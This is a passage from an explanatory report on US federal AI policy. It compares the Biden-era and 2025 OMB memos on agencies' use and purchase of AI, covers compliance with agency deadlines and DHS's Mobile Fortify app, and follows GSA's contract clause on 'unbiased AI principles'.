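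After the denial, however, the agency would have had to notify her that its use of AI had led to an adverse decision. Young gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example. The notice had to explain how to contact the agency and, where applicable, her right to appeal. The agency could have delayed the notice if she was under active criminal investigation. Once notified, she would have had access to human review where practicable.

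Under M-25-21, the agency must still test the system, assess its effects on civil rights and train the staff who act on its flags. The woman should still get a human review and a chance to appeal, if the agency considers this appropriate. But the memo doesn't require the agency to tell her that AI was involved. Other laws may entitle her to notice of the denial and perhaps a reason, such as "suspected fraud". She could then appeal and send documents proving her identity, but she wouldn't know to ask what the system had flagged or how often it is wrong.

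### How much changed

Brookings argued that the new requirements for testing, impact assessments, monitoring and human intervention are in line with the Biden memo. This is largely right, and some likely critics agreed. Anex-Ries of CDT told FedScoop that the new memo had kept a significant number of the old practices. Dennis Hirsch, who directs a program on data and governance at Ohio State University, told IAPP that there was more overlap than he had expected, although the new memos left out important things.

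Langevin is more critical, concluding that M-25-21 moved from actively reducing discrimination and offering opt-outs to providing remedies and appeals after the fact. This describes the changes to the six additional practices for rights-impacting AI fairly well, but not the whole memo, since its testing and impact assessments also aim to prevent harm. Vought did not strengthen appeals to make up for what he removed. He also dropped an after-the-fact safeguard, the notice of adverse decisions, which would have helped people decide whether to appeal.

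Brookings' reading holds for the people who run AI programs, since an agency that built a compliance process in 2024 can reuse most of it. The change is much larger for people affected by an agency's decisions, and Brookings' comparison does not discuss disparity testing, opt-outs or notices of adverse decisions.

### The December 2024 deadline

Few covered uses fully met M-24-10's deadline of December 1, 2024. The *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), from the government's council of chief information officers, counted 227 covered uses as of December 16, of which 206 (91%) had received extensions of up to a year.

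Agencies had, however, completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%, according to the same council's *AI in Action* (2024). A single missing item could mean that a use needed an extension. Langevin reported in *The Federation of American Scientists Calls on OMB...* (2025) that Homeland Security had documented in detail how it was mitigating the risks for 24 of its 29 high-risk uses.

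The number of covered uses rose as more reports came in. OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 351 covered uses out of 2,133 as of January 23, 2025, so the 91% should not be applied to the full set.

Many of the extensions probably never ran out, because M-25-21 gave agencies another 365 days from April 2025 to document the new practices.

### The April 2026 deadline

By the time the new deadline arrived, agencies had reported 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to GovExec (2026). FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied. The results were mixed:

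- **Veterans Affairs** completed the nine compliance entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four other uses or moved them back to the stage before deployment.
- **Labor** reported that it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. It listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.
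- **NASA** said that its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and the monitoring plan still in progress.
- **The State Department** had met some of the requirements for its two remaining high-impact uses but gave no information about appeals.
- **The EPA** had one deployed high-impact use, which did not yet meet all the requirements.
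- **The General Services Administration**, which runs shared services for other agencies, said it had not had to end any use, but its inventory did not sort uses by risk.
- **Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation** had posted no updated inventory and did not respond to FedScoop.

Veterans Affairs' result is the most encouraging because it had by far the most high-impact uses. NASA and the EPA had far fewer and still had gaps. If the two agencies kept their tools running without a waiver, they broke the rules. The State Department's missing entries are harder to judge because M-25-21 requires appeals only when appropriate.

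The Department of Homeland Security had the best excuse for missing the deadline, since a partial government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings rejected that excuse because the department had known about the deadline for a year. Anex-Ries added that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

### Homeland Security and Mobile Fortify

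Homeland Security posted its update in July 2026, more than three months late. It had filled in most of the safeguard entries for its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop, but the entries do not show whether the safeguards were in place between April and July. The department also retired several tools, including ICE's "Hurricane Score". ICE had used it since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely noncitizens were to abscond while living in their communities with cases pending.

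Some of the new entries are questionable. The Transportation Security Administration's screening tool, newly listed as high-impact, went live in June, and the department marked an appeal process as "not applicable". Bowman of CDT objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or kept from traveling. The January inventory listed an ICE translation tool used in immigration interviews as not yet deployed, although it had been running since June 2025.

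The department's most controversial high-impact tool is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that ICE and Customs and Border Protection began using in May 2025. An agent photographs someone, and the app compares the face with government records to confirm the person's identity. It can also compare fingerprints. In January 2026, ICE still had not finished the impact assessment, the monitoring plan, the fail-safe or the appeal process, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

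ICE did not clearly violate the rules in force when it launched the app in May 2025 without the safeguards. Vought's memo requires an impact assessment before deployment, but it gave agencies until April 2026 to document the safeguards. M-24-10 would have been stricter if it had still been in force. Under it, agencies had to apply for extensions before October 15, 2024, so ICE would have needed a waiver.

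Mobile Fortify was still in use in April 2026, when FedScoop found no updated inventory from the department. FedScoop's account of the July update does not mention the app, so it does not show whether ICE finished the four missing items. If any remained unfinished after April 3, ICE had to get a waiver or stop using the app.

### What agencies' own reports leave out

Nearly all these results come from agencies' own reports. An inventory can show that an agency claims to have finished an impact assessment, but not whether the assessment was good or whether staff follow it. It also can't reveal uses that the agency left out. GAO found in 2024 that Homeland Security did not verify whether the entries in its inventory were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity entries GAO checked was not.

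A complete inventory can therefore still give the public little information. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), GAO found in February 2026 that Homeland Security's January inventory contained the required information, but the entries gave little detail about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) were more critical in October, concluding in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE had not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. GAO made its finding before the April deadline, so the finding does not show that the department applied the minimum practices.

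Outside audits have found problems that the inventories did not show. As of April, the Small Business Administration (SBA) had identified no high-impact uses. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes a September report in which the agency's inspector general found that it had no process for identifying such uses and had never convened its AI governance board. The inspector general also found a pilot project, missing from the inventory, to detect fraud in pandemic loans. SBA managers disagreed with the inspector general that the project was high-impact, although the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

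The Internal Revenue Service has a similar problem on a larger scale. It uses AI for hundreds of purposes and has not assessed the risks of some of them, according to Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026).

### Staff for human review

Several of the surviving safeguards depend on having enough staff to carry them out. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contract support. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks they use (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An adviser at Customs and Border Protection favored keeping humans involved when speaking at the same event.

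Rojas was speaking about AI in general, and M-25-21 does not require a person to approve every action, even for high-impact AI. Limited privileges and monitoring may be enough for routine IT work, but not for the woman denied disaster aid, because the memo's appeals provision calls for timely human review, which requires staff with time to read her file.

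## The rules for buying AI

An agency that buys an AI system often cannot see its code or training data. If the use is high-impact, the agency must still test the system, assess its effects and monitor it, which requires the vendor's cooperation. After the sale, the vendor has little reason to provide more than the contract requires, so the agency's ability to carry out the minimum practices depends largely on the contract's terms.

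### The 2024 request for information

OMB started on the purchasing rules as soon as it finished M-24-10. On March 29, 2024, it published a notice (Federal Register, 2024) asking the public ten questions, with a month for replies. Four were about the market, including how to attract small businesses and how to avoid vendor lock-in, where an agency stays with a supplier because leaving would cost too much. The other six were about performance and risk, including what documentation, data and code vendors could provide to show compliance with M-24-10, and which tests agencies should run themselves.

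Most of the questions have a matching provision in M-24-18. OMB had asked about egress fees, which cloud companies charge customers for moving their data elsewhere, and the memo told agencies to seek services without them. OMB had also asked how to avoid buying systems that produce illegal content, and the memo required some vendors to filter known child sexual abuse material out of their training data as best they could. On OMB's question about standardizing the comparison between building AI and buying it, the memo only suggested that the council of CAIOs collect resources. M-24-18 does not credit any provision to a particular respondent, so it is unclear whose answers persuaded OMB.

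### What M-24-18 required, and for how long

Young signed M-24-18 on September 24, 2024, and it became public on October 3, when the White House published *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024). The memo exempted intelligence agencies and national security systems. It also exempted AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative and common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

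*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024) gave agencies until December 1, 2024, to bring existing contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into compliance, and required new ones to comply from the start. For other AI, the memo covered contracts that agencies put out to bid on or after March 23, 2025, 180 days after Young signed it, and renewals of older contracts after that date.

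OMB rescinded M-24-18 on April 3, 2025. By then the rules for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI had applied for about four months, and the general rules had covered new solicitations for 11 days. Agencies probably awarded few contracts under the general rules, because choosing a vendor usually takes longer than 11 days.

Contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI had to let the agency test the system in real-world conditions or require the vendor to supply test results detailed enough to verify. Agencies had to use their own data for independent evaluations and keep it from the vendor where practicable. Withholding the data makes it harder for a vendor to tune a product to the test. M-24-18 also listed eight kinds of information that agencies had to consider requiring from vendors, including where the training data came from and how well the system worked for different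 demographic groups.

Vendors also needed a process for reporting serious malfunctions, which gave agencies a way to learn of failures that only the vendor could see. Vendors had to tell the agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a serious malfunction had occurred, or in "a timely manner", depending on its severity. Each agency could decide what counted as serious, and had to include this term in its contracts only "to the greatest extent practicable".

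Young added separate terms for generative AI that an agency buys for general use across several offices. Vendors had to make realistic AI-generated images, audio and video identifiable, for example with watermarks. They also had to document how they trained the model and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Agencies could not favor proprietary models over open-source ones merely because they were proprietary.

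### What M-25-22 changed

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) kept most of the commercial protections and dropped most of the terms aimed at particular harms.

| Contract term | M-24-18 (2024) | M-25-22 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training public or commercial AI with agency data without consent | Best practice | Agency procedures should ensure it, for non-public data |
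| Protection against lock-in | Yes, including no egress fees where practicable | Yes, without mention of egress fees |
| Agency's right to test and monitor | Required for rights- and safety-impacting AI | Required for AI contracts generally, "where applicable" |
| Disclosure of test results by the agency | Contract may not forbid it | Contract may not forbid internal disclosure |
| Vendor reports of serious incidents | Yes, where practicable | No |
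| Vendor's tests for discrimination | "Where appropriate" | No |
| Vendor's help with notices and appeals | Yes, for rights-impacting AI | No specific term |
| Disclosure of copyrighted training material | Yes | No |
| Notice before the vendor adds AI features | Agencies should require it | Agencies should consider requiring it |
| Special terms for biometrics and generative AI | Yes | Left to future "playbooks" |
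| Environmental impact of generative AI | Agencies should consider it | No |
| Preference for American AI | No | Yes |

M-24-18 listed limits on training AI with government data among its best practices, under which contracts "should permanently prohibit" such training. M-25-22, its 2025 replacement, is slightly firmer, because contract terms on government data must follow the procedures that each agency adopts. The government loses little by limiting the prohibition to non-public data, because a vendor can obtain public data anyway.

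M-24-18 required contracts to give agencies the right to test and monitor AI only when it was rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Its 2025 replacement, M-25-22, calls for that right in AI contracts generally. It also tells agencies to test competing products of any type of AI before choosing one, as far as practicable. On paper, an agency buying a low-risk tool is therefore in a stronger position than it was in 2024.

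M-24-18 barred contracts that stopped agencies from disclosing how they test an AI system and what they find. Its 2025 replacement, M-25-22, protects only internal disclosure. A vendor can now ask for a term that keeps poor results from the public, and the memo gives the agency no grounds to refuse.

Vought rescinded the old rules immediately but applied the new ones only to solicitations issued from September 30, 2025, 180 days after signing, and to renewals after that date. For almost six months, neither M-24-18 nor M-25-22 set terms for new AI solicitations. M-25-22 also sets no deadline for fixing existing contracts, as the 2024 memo did. M-25-21 can therefore require an agency to run tests that an older contract does not allow, and M-25-22 does not require the agency to fix the contract until it is renewed.

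### The preference for American AI

Vought's main addition is a policy "to buy American" and to use AI products "developed and produced in the United States" as much as possible. The memo cites Trump's Executive Order 14179 as the source of this policy, although that order is about American leadership in AI, not purchasing specifically.

The policy of favoring American AI is vague for a contracting officer to apply. M-25-22 does not define an American product, so it is unclear whether the policy favors a model trained in Virginia on chips from Taiwan, or a freely downloadable Chinese model that an American firm adapts and hosts. The memo also sets no price advantage for American bidders and doesn't specify how much performance an agency should give up to buy American. Its table of required actions omits the policy. The policy may still influence close decisions, since an official who picks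 a foreign product might have to explain why.

### How a contract carries the minimum practices

M-25-22 requires contracts to ensure compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact uses. This can be difficult because the practices bind the agency. A vendor cannot decide an appeal or accept a risk on the government's behalf, but it can supply information for an impact assessment, give the agency access for testing, and help it monitor the system afterward.

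Before an agency asks for bids, officials must identify the uses they can reasonably foresee and, as far as practicable, make an initial determination of whether any is likely to be high-impact. When practicable, they must then tell vendors in the solicitation whether a high-impact use is likely and what documentation the agency will need from them. A vendor who learns of these demands after signing might charge extra to meet them or refuse.

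The purchasing memo, M-25-22, misstates the definition of high-impact AI, on which these rules depend. Its footnote describes high-impact AI as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision, whereas M-25-21 says "a principal basis". The footnote's test is narrower because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis. M-25-21 should prevail because the footnote adopts that memo's meaning, but a contracting officer who reads only M-25-22 could leave the safeguards out of a contract that needs them.

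An agency might buy a general-purpose tool, such as a chatbot, for drafting emails and later use it to assess benefit claims. M-24-18 required agencies to update contract terms when a use became rights-impacting or safety-impacting. M-25-22 asks agencies to anticipate such uses at the start, but does not expressly require them to amend the contract if they fail to foresee one.

### An example: buying a face-matching service

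Suppose a federal police agency wants a service that compares a photo of an unknown suspect with 10 million photos on file. Even if the service mistakes only one pair of strangers in a million for the same person, each search will bring up about ten innocent people. The agency needs to know how often and for whom such errors happen, and whether it can adjust the service to reduce them.

If the agency had asked for bids in January 2025, M-24-18 would have applied because identifying suspects was presumed to be rights-impacting. Young recommended detailed terms for this kind of purchase:

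- The vendor shows that it did not train the system on unlawfully collected data, and that the system is accurate enough across different groups in operational tests.
- Where practicable, the vendor submits the system to the face recognition evaluations of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- The agency can set a minimum similarity score, so that weaker matches do not appear.
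- The system rejects photos of poor quality, shows scores beside the candidates whenever possible, and keeps logs for auditors.

The contract would also have had to give the agency time and access to test the service on its own photos. As far as practicable, the vendor would have had to report serious malfunctions and help the agency notify people the system had harmed.

If the agency asks for bids in January 2026, M-25-22 applies. The agency must again treat the use as probably high-impact, test the competing services where practicable, and secure the right to monitor the winning service with the agency's own photos. But the memo does not mention similarity scores, photo quality, logs or NIST's evaluations. Vought left biometrics to a market research playbook that OMB would write later, which is weaker than a list of contract terms.

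A competent agency could still ask for everything on Young's list. Most of it was only a recommendation in 2024, so fewer requirements were lost than you might expect from the difference in length. But an agency buying its first face-matching service must now know to ask for these things itself. The new memo also favors American vendors, but gives no guidance for when the most accurate system comes from a Japanese one.

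### "Unbiased AI principles"

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means that models should be factually accurate and admit uncertainty. To be ideologically neutral, they should not favor what the order treats as ideological dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2025 OMB issued guidance, M-26-04, on putting the principles into contracts.

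The first principle makes sense because agencies need accurate answers. The second is harder to turn into a contract term because people disagree about which statements are ideological. A vendor therefore cannot easily prove that its model complies, and officials could apply the term to answers they dislike. These problems became acute when the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, tried to write a standard clause.

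### GSA's contract clause

GSA circulated a first draft of its AI clause in January 2026, an informal draft in March, and a formal request for comments on June 17, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The March draft came soon after the government's public break with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over whether agencies could use its AI for "all lawful purposes". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* gives this dispute as background to the clause.

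The March draft, the General Services Administration's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), barred foreign AI systems from GSA contracts, as Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* reported. This would have turned Vought's preference for American systems into a ban on foreign ones. The draft cited M-25-22 and repeated its phrase "developed and produced in the United States" to define American systems, but did not clarify what the phrase meant. It also gave the government a license to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose".

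In June GSA dropped that license, limited the clause to LLMs, and added protections for contractors. These included a cap on what contractors would owe for shutting down a system and a chance to fix problems before GSA ended a contract for cause (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). But the terms on unbiased AI became stricter, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

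The proposed GSA clause drew more than 75 comments. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the unbiased AI principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a vendors' association, complained that it was unclear when the clause applied and that it departed from normal commercial practice (*Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026).

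GSA issued the final clause at the end of September 2026, with effect from October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, described several concessions:

- The clause no longer applies to AI that contractors use only internally, unless a contracting officer decides otherwise.
- Subcontractors are bound only if they handle government data. Nvidia had argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".
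- Restrictions on foreign control no longer extend to open-source components or to models whose makers publish the code, weights and data. Models with only public weights do not get this exception.
- The cap on shutdown costs is 25% of the affected order.

GSA also removed the list of unbiased AI principles and the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model give accurate, objective answers and acknowledge uncertainty. In effect, GSA kept the truth-seeking requirement and cut most of the ideological neutrality requirement. Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that Jessica Tillipman, who directs procurement law studies at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah". Tillipman added that GSA's options were limited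 while the executive order remained in force.

The critics still worry about enforcement. The government may still run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but objected that nobody knows what ideological content means. Anex-Ries of CDT thought the final version left less room for political misuse, though an official could still try to coerce a vendor. The government can also suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension until the vendor had fixed performance problems. A vendor worried about losing sales might therefore change its model's answers even if the government never formally rules against the vendor.

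The clause restores some of the reporting that Vought dropped. A contractor must give notice within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. It has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the model perform worse. These duties are narrower than Young's incident reports, because a model can harm somebody without either a violation or a change. They also apply only to LLMs, so they normally wouldn't cover the police agency's face-matching service.

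GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that applies as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts but do not have to. GSA planned to add it on November 6, 2026, to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts open to agencies across the government.
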